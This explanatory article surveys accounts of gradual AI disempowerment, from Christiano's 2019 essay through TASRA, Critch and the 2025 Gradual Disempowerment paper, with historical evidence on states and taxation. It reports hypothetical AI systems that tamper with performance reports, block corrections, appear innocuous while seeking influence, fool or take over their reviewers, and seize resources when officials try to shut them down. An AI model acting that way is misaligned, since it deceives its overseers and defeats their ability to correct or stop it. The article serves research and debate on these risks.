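# Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse: accounts of slow AI failure after 2023

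## The 2019 account of slow AI failure

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as artificial intelligence takes over the work and decisions through which people exercise that influence. Much of the wider debate about catastrophic risk from AI has focused on a faster scenario, in which one very capable system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else. Writers on slow failure ask whether people can instead lose control of their future over years, perhaps without any decisive event, and what has to go wrong for that to happen.

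Paul Christiano's online essay *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, gives an account of slow AI failure that starts from a defect in the AI systems themselves. Christiano worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center. Most accounts published between 2024 and 2026 start instead from the dependence of economies and states on human labor and thought.

### Intent alignment and proxies

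The defect is a failure of intent alignment. Christiano had defined the idea a year earlier, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares the system to a human assistant who works hard for an employer and buys apples, believing the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because the mistake comes from a lack of knowledge, not from bad intent. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, since nobody has a clear account of what "trying" means for a machine. It can't simply mean pursuing whatever the developers optimized the system for, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and humans do not try to maximize it.

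A developer might end up with a system that is trying to do something else because of how it is trained. In machine learning, nobody writes down the rules that the system follows. A training program adjusts the system through trial and error on an enormous scale, in whatever direction raises a score. Many of the things people care about are slow or difficult to observe, so the developer scores a measurable proxy, such as reported crime for actual safety. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article on proxy failure, argues that when people pursue a goal by optimizing an imperfect proxy in a complex system, the optimization itself tends to push the proxy away from the goal.

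In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that runs a warehouse's logistics. Reports on delivery times go back to a data center, where they become training data for the next version. Ordinarily, a system that aims at good logistics behaves the same as one that aims at good reports. If the system tampers with the reports and somebody notices, a correction labeling the tampering as bad goes into the training data. The next version could learn the safe lesson, that it should get on with the logistics. The same data would equally support an unsafe lesson, that a system tampering with the reports must also stop any correction from reaching the data center.

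### Part I: measured goals win out

Part I of the 2019 essay applies this problem to a whole society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the election's effect on the society he wants appears late, if at all, and nobody can repeat the election to compare results. Helping him requires understanding why an action will turn out well. Christiano draws the same distinction between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live good lives, and between increasing a person's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources.

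Institutions already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a vast space of possible actions for whatever improves the measured result. The central claim of Part I is that people now strongly influence society's direction by thinking and talking about the future they want, but that this influence will weaken relative to reasoning developed by trial and error. In this account, easily measured goals eventually set society's course.

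Christiano's examples show what this would look like to people living through it. Corporations deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, until the most profitable approach is to manipulate consumers and capture regulators. A police force reduces complaints and raises the reported sense of security, but eventually does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators optimize laws to look as if they address real problems, and end up undermining voters' ability to perceive problems. Perhaps the most telling example is an investor who, on paper, owns shares in increasingly profitable companies and occasionally tries to spend the profits on changing the world. The investor's advisers have become better at producing an impression of impact than at producing impact, so the investor's wealth no longer brings control. Christiano returned to this example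 in the interview, describing a very rich person who gives instructions, but nothing ever quite happens and there is no way to find out whom to hold accountable.

The police example has a precedent that involved no AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, with figures that affect promotion and pay. Officers responded by under-reporting crime. In one year, by Clarke's account, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are poor evidence for the size of the gap, though the mechanism is clear enough. People eventually caught the misreporting, but Clarke doubts they would catch a machine-learning system as easily, since such systems are hard to interpret.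 Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that machine-learning systems are easier to interpret than humans, so replacing officials one at a time should not reduce transparency much. He allowed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be more opaque than the institution.

People will try to repair the proxies, and Christiano thinks they will succeed for a while. In the interview he describes an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. This employee can do a lot of useful work. If the employee fakes the week's figures and the employer finds out a week later, the employer can start judging by the month, and after the next trick by the year. Each extension fixes every problem seen so far, but it does not change the employee's motive, and the only deceptions left are longer or more elaborate than any on record. At the limit,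 the employee's best strategy is to fool the reviewer irreversibly or to take over the reviewing. Filan asked why people would rely on such a transparently silly fix. Christiano answered that it would not look silly, because the employee has never done anything bad that went undiscovered for five years, and whether that could happen is a hard empirical question until it does.

Fixing the problem also becomes more complicated as the economy does. Once people can no longer manage it unaided, they hand the work to AI systems, which developers have again selected for some measurable result, perhaps one measured over a longer period. The combined optimization of millions of systems with simple goals then works against large-scale attempts to fix the problem.

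In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", he expects no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense the problem, and populist movements push for reform without a clear goal. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, and reasonably so, because people really are getting richer for a time and the trouble looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

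Readers disputed how stable such a stage would be. One commenter thought people would probably solve Part I by default, because they could use the same advancing AI to strengthen human reasoning. Another expected the stage to end in one of two ways. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. Much depends on whether AI turns out to be better at helping people think or at gaming what they measure. Christiano argues from the nature of training that it will be better at gaming, but his essay is a few pages long and offers no data.

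### Part II: influence-seeking systems

Part I describes systems that more or less pursue the proxies people give them, while Part II considers systems that do not. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence, for the sake of whatever final goal, will score well if it understands its situation well enough, because people keep high-scoring systems and give them more to do. People cannot use the score to distinguish this policy from one that straightforwardly does the job. Christiano uses "influence" to mean more than persuasion. After a Vox article took him to be talking about social influence, he explained that control of the military was a central example.

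Christiano says that he does not know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because influence is useful for a wide range of goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training makes small modifications to systems that already work, so a system might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to pay off in training. He finds this only partly reassuring, because at some later stage a slight increase in influence-seeking would raise the score just as well as a slightly better conception of the goal. He considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people made a concerted effort to prevent it. He was more guarded in 2021, when he told Filan that systems with arbitrary goals that play along in training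 were a "radically more speculative" worry than systems that grab their own score.

Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. Any test for good behavior also rewards appearing to behave well, and an influence-seeking system has a strong incentive to do that. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and they depend on the suppressor knowing or understanding something that the influence-seeker does not. When AI systems outthink people, people must automate the immune systems too, and the training that produces those is subject to the same pressure toward influence-seeking.

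For some time, nothing dramatic happens. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look innocuous in order to gain influence. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated corporation that absconds with money, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources when officials discover its misbehavior and try to shut it down. People understand the danger in general terms but don't know how large it is, and mitigation is expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have prompted them to act.

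In Christiano's account, the turning point comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, cooperation is the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain influence, but afterwards it may not be. He expects the breakdown to come during a period of strain, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended. The disruption pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and they fail too, while frightened people make matters worse. Unlike after an ordinary collapse, a population of capable influence-seeking systems remains, and people probably cannot get rid of it. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also sketches a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their means of responding depend on the same systems.

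The sharpest objection in the comments was to the correlated failure. One reader argued that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they ought to police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, the reader added, but that doesn't make it likely. Another replied that most leaders, particularly in rich democracies, see nothing to gain from a coup, and that many military commanders in China's Warlord Era broke away without any strong means of coordination. The objector came to think that the answer depends on scale. Coordinated defection looks difficult if each system has about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. A later reader reread the essay for concrete examples, found its account of the cascade too vague to distinguish a recoverable shock from an irrecoverable one, and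 became less confident in the scenario. That complaint seems fair, because Part II gives a reason to expect systems to defect once they would benefit from it but says little about when that would be.

### Conditions and premises

Christiano says these are the problems he expects if people fail to solve intent alignment, but he wrote in the comments that his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. When a reader listed other dangers, including AI propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane, he classed several as separate problems outside his subject.

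His other condition is that AI is deployed reasonably broadly. He thinks that if AI progress is fast enough, the same basic problems play out inside a single laboratory. Clarke takes the condition to mean that AI must already be responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. This is stronger than what the essay states, but it fits a story in which software runs companies and police forces.

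"Slow" here means slow compared with an overnight takeover. Christiano acknowledged that Part I might seem brief to an onlooker, and that if the world has changed beyond recognition by 2050, few people may care what happened in 2048 and 2049. In 2021 he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor essentially obsolete.

The argument as a whole comes down to eight premises:

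1. Nobody has solved intent alignment, so developers cannot reliably build systems that try to do what people want.
2. Companies, police forces, armies and governments nevertheless deploy AI widely and let it make their decisions.
3. Developers find capable systems by trial and error against a score, without understanding how the systems reason.
4. Trial and error serves easily measured goals far better than hard-to-measure ones, and under strong optimization the proxies come apart from what people care about.
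5. People cannot keep repairing the proxies, because the repair work itself outgrows human reasoning and passes to AI systems.
6. Trial and error also turns up influence-seeking systems, and their scores do not give them away.
7. Attempts to suppress these systems fail, because the suppression depends on AI that comes out of the same kind of training.
8. Society comes to rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing at once, and some shock sets off such a failure.

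Both parts depend on premises 1 to 3. Part I also depends on premises 4 and 5, and Part II on 6, 7 and 8. Part II can follow Part I or overtake it.

Premise 5 is that the loss is permanent, and Clarke thought the essay did not explain this well enough. He proposed several mechanisms to fill the gap, and relied on two of them for permanence. These were dependence on AI, with the resulting loss of human skills, and active resistance to correction by the AI systems. Christiano gave Filan similar reasons. People would have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to instead, and the AI systems, by then collectively more powerful than humans, could prevent the change.

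Premise 1 may matter less than it seems to. Clarke wrote in a footnote that he feared Part I could happen even if intent alignment were satisfactorily solved, but he left that possibility for another time. The later accounts of slow failure address it.

None of the eight premises mentions wages or the value of human labor. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), Christiano predicted that human wages would fall, "probably very far", and that the great majority of people would not work. But he listed this separately from the possibility that human values would stop being the only thing shaping the future. He guessed that faster growth and lower wages would leave people better off on balance, with wealth reaching them mainly through ownership of some of the machines. He thought the reduced influence of human values was probably negative, and more important in the long run.

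He came close to connecting the two. He observed that PepsiCo remains at the mercy of human interests, by design and by the necessity of its structure, because it is just a bunch of humans working together. But he worried about the values an automated PepsiCo's machines would pursue, and did not ask what bargaining power its former employees would have left. The 2019 essay has the same focus, and nobody in its two stories has to lose a job before losing influence or protection. Its investor keeps a fortune but loses influence because the advisers are deceptive, and its citizens lose the protection of the police because the software optimizes the wrong number.

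## Competition, enfeeblement and missing accountability in the risk taxonomies of 2023 and 2024

In the 2019 account, people hand decisions to machines that turn out to be pursuing other goals. Several texts from 2023 and 2024 focus more on delegation itself, giving reasons why people would delegate more than they want to and why the result could be bad even if each system does what its user asks.

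Three ideas from these texts recur in the later debate. Competition pressures actors to delegate to machines even when they would rather keep people in charge, because they expect to lose to rivals who don't. Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill and self-reliance as people delegate more to machines. Accountability is missing when the actions of many parties together cause a harm and none of them is primarily responsible. These problems are easy to confuse because one often leads to another, but each can occur alone.

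### Competitive pressure and the selection argument

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the risks by cause: malicious use, an AI race, accidents in organizations, and rogue AI systems. The AI race covers competitive pressure on both companies and militaries. In the paper's military example, leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI if they give their weapons more autonomy, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see defeat as an existential threat may accept the 10 percent risk. Their rivals reason the same way, so everyone bears the risk and no side gains a lasting advantage.

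The figures are illustrative. The argument requires only that whoever delegates gains an advantage and that no agreement to limit delegation holds, so it applies even if the AI's goals have no defect. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to coordinate and stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could not recover.

Three months earlier, Hendrycks (2023) had made a more general argument, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, about how competition affects AI systems themselves. Evolution by natural selection occurs in any population, with or without genes, that meets three conditions Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

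Variation means that individuals in a population differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, because an army, a company and a private person want different things from them, and because varied groups of systems tend to make better decisions than a single one. He doubts that the value of variety will give humans a lasting place as a source of different judgment, and compares this to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which does not improve its verdicts.

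Retention means that each generation at least partly resembles the one before. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, reuse data and training methods, and imitate their competitors' successes.

Differential fitness means that some variants spread faster than others. Useful systems spread, but so do systems that only appear useful and systems that are awkward to switch off because daily work depends on them. Hendrycks also argues that a system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must merely avoid getting caught. The less constrained system will therefore sometimes earn more, and companies that use it will gain on those that don't.

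He concludes that the most influential systems will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that increase their own spread at others' expense. This requires no intention, and a system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in this sense. The definition is broad enough to cover ordinary automation as well as deception and resistance to shutdown, but evidence of automation is not evidence of the other two.

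The three conditions also guarantee less than the conclusion. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory that contains no reference to biology. In its usual form it reads:

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w

Here z is a trait, w is the number of descendants that a variant leaves, and Δz is the change in the trait between a variant and its descendants. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more descendants, and selection then spreads the trait. The formula holds for any trait, so whether selfishness spreads depends on whether selfish systems leave more descendants, and that depends on who does the selecting. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example of evolution outside biology. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and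 insecure, and Chrome spread. This selection by users made browsers better for people.

Hendrycks's argument therefore also requires that people lose control over which AI systems are selected. He expects AI systems to take over the development of other AI systems, and companies to choose whatever competes best. As evidence for the second point, Hendrycks and colleagues cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise capital, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to focus more on safety and which later accepted that it had to commercialize. These cases show competition changing how AI companies fund themselves, but they are weaker evidence that customers will end up with systems that deceive them.

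Evolution also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might do so between humans and AI. People help those who can repay them, but AI systems would have that reason only as long as humans had something to offer. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. The point about repayment anticipates the arguments of 2025, because it makes people's safety depend on their usefulness. Hendrycks applies it to how AI systems would treat humans, while the later writers apply it to how employers and governments treat their own people.

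### Enfeeblement

Hendrycks and colleagues expect enfeeblement to come from "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup. As problems become more complex and fast-moving, people hand tasks to AI for convenience, and only more AI can then manage the added complexity. People have little reason to learn what machines do better, so they lose the know-how they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen even if society provided for everyone who had lost a job.

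Clarke used the loss of human skills to explain why the failure in Christiano's essay would be permanent. Hendrycks treats this loss as a danger in its own right, one that solving intent alignment would not prevent. Even AI that does exactly as people tell it can cause the loss, because a system built to be as helpful as possible takes over more and more of what its user used to do.

The evidence he offers is thin. He mentions people who can hardly find their way around their own neighborhood without Google Maps, and a 2021 survey in which two thirds of respondents could not spell "separate". People drop skills they no longer need, but this is often reasonable. Hardly anyone today can shoe a horse, and nobody has lost control of their life as a result. Enfeeblement threatens people's control if they lose skills they need to supervise the machines or manage without them, and the spelling survey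 doesn't show such a loss.

### Harm without a responsible party

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by accountability. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed their method from safety engineering. Engineers start from the failure that they want to avoid and split its possible causes with questions until every case has a place. Critch and Russell ask five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, going on to the next question only if the answer is yes:

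1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or a military, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they showed "willful indifference".
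5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, the harm is "criminal weaponization", and if so it is "state weaponization".

Their main story of slow failure, the "production web", falls under diffusion of responsibility. Competing companies sell management software so good that managers automate most of their own jobs. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Quality of life rises in almost every country, and some workers receive enough severance pay to retire. Companies that insist on keeping human workers fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. Auditors can barely understand them, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the web is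 harmful, people depend on it for basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In Critch and Russell's analysis, competition for speed drives the handover, and people fail to agree on when to slow down. Once the loop closes, the companies no longer have any incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being. This is the clearest forerunner of the 2025 arguments, because people lose protection when the economy no longer needs them as workers or customers. However, it covers only companies, and a full account of disempowerment also has to explain what happens to culture and the state. The story also shares the 2019 defect, since each company's software pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status that it learned by imitating business leaders.

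TASRA sorts harms by who is accountable, not by how fast they arrive, so slow failures can fall into other classes too. In another TASRA story, a single company sells software that mediates between governments. The software settles small disputes to everyone's satisfaction while making the agreements ever more complicated, and the governments slowly lose the ability to manage foreign affairs without it. This harm counts as "worse than expected" because one well-meaning company made the tool. The stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 was over in minutes, but it counts as diffusion of responsibility because trading programs from many firms interacted to cause it, briefly wiping out more than a trillion dollars of US stock value. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), TASRA leaves out how many people take part in causing a catastrophe and does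 not explicitly consider the killing of all humans.

### One case: a hospital hands over triage

A hypothetical hospital buys software for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The software tries to do what the hospital wants and ranks patients at least as well as the nurses do.

The managers want a nurse to confirm every ranking. A neighboring hospital drops that step, treats more patients an hour and wins the insurers' contracts, so the managers drop it too. A rule that binds both hospitals would relieve this competitive pressure, but better software would not.

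The same software could cause enfeeblement even in a hospital with no rivals, such as the only one on an island. If nurses there accepted its rankings for years, new nurses would never learn to rank the patients in a crowded waiting room themselves. When a power cut took the software down, nobody on the shift could do the work. Even on ordinary days, nobody could tell a bad ranking from a good one. Regular shifts without the software would help, though a hospital with competitors would be tempted to cut them.

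Accountability can be missing even when there are no rivals and the nurses keep their skills. Suppose the triage program uses predictions from an ambulance-dispatch program and sends its rankings to a program that assigns beds, and each program comes from a different vendor. Patients with vague symptoms wait a little longer at every stage, and some of them die, although every program meets its specification. Under its first question, TASRA would classify this as diffusion of responsibility. If one vendor had made all three programs, the families would know whom to sue, and TASRA would classify the same deaths as worse than expected.

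In all three versions, the hospital still exists to treat patients, and somebody still pays it to do so. The three notions explain how people lose control of how it works, but not what would happen to its purpose if nobody with money or power needed the patients to be well.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, AI threatens humanity through abrupt, large-scale events. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

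Kasirzadeh wrote partly to connect two groups of researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns, which were about human survival, were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms that concern ethicists, such as manipulation and surveillance, could add up to an existential catastrophe.

Her method is systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through a network and other parts amplify it, as when one AI system builds on another's error. Past a threshold, a minor shock can change the state of the whole system. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military, and illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. In it, synthetic content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks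 that attack power grids, and people under constant surveillance censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems maintain themselves.

These are features of a thought experiment, not predictions. Kasirzadeh compares this build-up with that of greenhouse gases, whose individual emissions seem minor. But scientists can measure greenhouse gases, while her paper does not estimate the critical thresholds. Without a measure of resilience, it is hard to tell whether a society is close to collapse or absorbing its troubles.

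Kasirzadeh first published the paper in January 2024 and later prepared a version for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. It gave the later debate a clear alternative to sudden takeover by describing how harms in one domain feed into others. Her hypothesis ends in breakdown, whereas in the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" institutions keep running without people, an outcome that would need no trigger. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes the 2025 outcome as a state that works effectively but has no mechanisms of democratic participation, and objects that both accounts leave out meaningful opposition.

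### Extinction through industrial automation

Critch returned to the production web sixteen months after TASRA. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, attached probabilities and dates to it. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all kinds of human work, with 80 percent probability before the end of 2029. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15 percent, and divided the other 85 as follows:

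| How extinction comes about | Probability | When |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35 percent | 28 of the 35 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| People keep control at first, then gradually cede the Earth to AGI | a further 50 percent | 40 of the 50 points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |

He confirmed in the comments on the post that the two figures do not overlap. So in the 65 percent of cases in which people survive the first systems, about three quarters still end in extinction. The numbers are his own judgment, based on years of study and private forecasting rather than a model. Little could test the gradual part of his estimate before 2030.

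Critch separates a machine economy of industries that machines need, such as mining, utilities and freight, from a human economy of industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and education. In this scenario, the machine economy grows while the human one declines, and people die from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. The hypothetical hospital belongs to the human economy, so it could close for lack of resources even if its triage software worked perfectly.

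In TASRA, companies drift until nobody can stop them, but by 2024 Critch expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to knowingly tolerate the process, out of selfishness, short-sightedness or a belief that machines should succeed humanity. He calls this attitude successionism, and estimates from informal conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 percent of AI developers share it, perhaps as many as 10 percent. Obedient AI would not help, because it would obey these people too. Under TASRA's classification questions, a developer who foresees extinction and accepts it belongs under willful indifference. This takes Critch closer to the 2025 view that aligned systems are not enough, but his version relies on a minority with unusual attitudes, and the evidence for its size is informal.

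A commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and that AI could help them recognize the danger and agree on a response if the process takes years. Another reader asked how people could keep laws in their favor without economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch answered that they couldn't. He argued that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and he chose healthcare because people still have influence there as its final customers. He did not explain how those customers would keep paying once machines did all the work.

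## Why institutions that depend on people tend to serve them

Critch's argument leaves open where people's economic and political power comes from today. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, offers an explanation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because they need people in order to run, so AI that made people dispensable would remove the main reason this happens. A version of the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

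### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. People take part in large systems, such as governments and economies, that shape their collective future. These systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly reward and produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and the systems also rely on human labor and thought.
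3. If the systems came to rely less on human labor and thought, both influences would weaken, and the systems might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. A company can use its wealth to change regulations, for example, and then use the new regulations to become wealthier.
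6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Eventually they may be unable even to feed and protect themselves.

Claims 1 and 2 describe the present, and the rest is a forecast that depends heavily on claim 2. If institutions served people mainly because of laws or moral concern, replacing human labor would change much less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But being needed is not enough to make institutions serve people, since slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved and still treated them badly.

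### Explicit control and implicit alignment

An institution's "alignment" here means the degree to which it satisfies what people want. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that institutions are just or that they satisfy people completely. In their example, a person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a complicated supply chain going. The buyer has money to spend mainly from being able to do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and payments for labor have stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

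These figures show that the economy relies on people, but not that it serves them well. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many institutions have no outside reference point for measuring alignment. Claim 1 therefore rests on ordinary observation, though it is modest enough that most people in prosperous democracies would probably accept it.

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately steer an institution. In politics this includes voting and public consultation. In the economy it includes strikes, boycotts, donations, buying according to one's values and choosing which industry to work in. In culture it includes education, criticism and content moderation.

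Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot run without their labor, thought or consent. Nobody has to intend the result. A café owner who wants to stay in business must sell coffee that people like and offer wages that baristas will accept. Culture has had a similar constraint, because until now ideas and customs have needed human minds to spread. A custom that ruined the communities practicing it tended to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a custom can become, though very harmful customs can still survive.

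Unlike implicit alignment, explicit control involves people trying to steer an institution. Kulveit and colleagues blur this distinction slightly by listing consumer choice under explicit control and later treating most consumer behavior as implicit. Buying coffee because it tastes good contributes to implicit alignment, while switching to a brand because it pays farmers better is an attempt at explicit control.

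Much explicit control depends on implicit alignment, which matters for claim 3. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. An election result takes effect because officials count the votes and soldiers accept the outcome. An institution that no longer needed people could therefore stop responding to their deliberate demands as well. Kulveit and colleagues add that this dependence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

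### Taxes, war and representation

Kulveit and colleagues begin their historical case with a 1990 book by Charles Tilly, an American sociologist who studied how European states formed. They cite it for the idea that states became more inclusive because they needed their citizens' taxes, labor and military service.

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) gives a less flattering account of the process. Rulers fought wars to hold off their rivals. To pay for the wars, they taxed their subjects and encouraged the growth of capital that they could borrow. The fighting, taxing and borrowing produced national states, which nobody had set out to build. Tilly compares the result to a protection racket. In an example he borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince can keep enemies out and subjects in line for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes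 and keeps the other 25 million as tribute.

This prince depends on his subjects for all his revenue, and he still takes as much as he can. Dependence gives him a reason to keep them alive and productive, but not to let them vote. In Tilly's account, rulers conceded protection and limits on their own power because their subjects resisted. Tilly admits that his essay contains "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is better read as a proposed mechanism than as proof.

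In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis disputes the idea that parliaments began with rulers trading representation for taxes. She finds that in England, the case that inspired the theory, representation started as a duty. Thirteenth-century kings ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities to whatever Parliament decided. The communities had to pay the representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be twice the daily wage for military service. Nobles who failed to attend the king's court risked looking like rebels.

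On this account, England developed a strong parliament because its kings were already powerful enough to tax the nobility. Nobles who could not escape taxation had a reason to organize and limit it. In France, social groups were independent enough to resist the king's demands, and representation never became the organizing principle of government.

Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining mattered once parliaments existed and people sought further rights and broader membership. That leaves part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument intact, because most ordinary people gained political rights in this later period. But in her account, people's usefulness to the state is only part of the explanation. They also needed an institution in which to press their demands, and the first to use it effectively were already powerful.

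Rulers sometimes raised the money without conceding representation. Earlier research found that authoritarian regimes built centralized states in some places and representative regimes did so in others. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) build on this research and conclude that a state's success in raising taxes for war depended on how well its regime suited its economy.

### Compliance and officials' discretion

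States also need people to cooperate without constant force. Margaret Levi, a political scientist, developed this point in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which Kulveit and colleagues cite. Levi calls paying taxes "quasi-voluntary" because taxpayers choose to pay, but the state will coerce them if they refuse. In the later *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler connect cooperation to legitimacy, by which they mean popular acceptance of officials' right to govern. They argue that a government can expect people to vote, volunteer for military service, pay taxes and accept enlistment more readily if they regard it as legitimate.

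This is good evidence that states need consent, but it doesn't show how they get it. People may accept a government because it treats them well, or because it has taught them to accept it. Tilly doubts that legitimacy depends mainly on popular acceptance. He prefers the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition, in which a ruler's legitimacy depends mostly on whether other power holders will back the ruler's decisions.

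The people who carry out a government's decisions can also protect the public. Clerks, police officers and judges use their own judgment when they apply laws, and soldiers can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian state needs people to act for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government therefore cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its security forces, and that automated police and armies would weaken this safeguard.

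Rulers who depend on other people's judgment have a reason to respect it, but also a reason to reduce their dependence. During the unrest in France between 1830 and 1832, members of the National Guard joined the crowds they were meant to control. According to Tilly, European rulers had long relied on local magnates to govern for them, who had wide discretion and sometimes sided with rebels. Governments gradually replaced these magnates with officials and police forces that answered to the government.

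Officials' discretion protects only the people they sympathize with. A police officer can quietly decline to enforce a law that protects people as well as a cruel one.

### What mass schooling shows

Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as a necessary response to the state's dependence on its citizens, since states needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to defend themselves. They cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan in support, but in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) she argues that the motive was to teach people to obey.

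Paglayan assembled primary school enrollment rates for 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. For 23 of them, she had data from before and after a civil war involving the state. She compared enrollment in these countries with enrollment in those that had not yet had such a war. In the 12 cases where the war took place under a nondemocratic regime, average enrollment rose from 20 percent before the war to 32 percent within 20 years. She estimates that the war added 11.2 percentage points to enrollment. Enrollment in the two groups moved in parallel before the wars, which makes the comparison more credible. Banking crises had no similar effect, so a general sense of crisis is unlikely to explain the increase.

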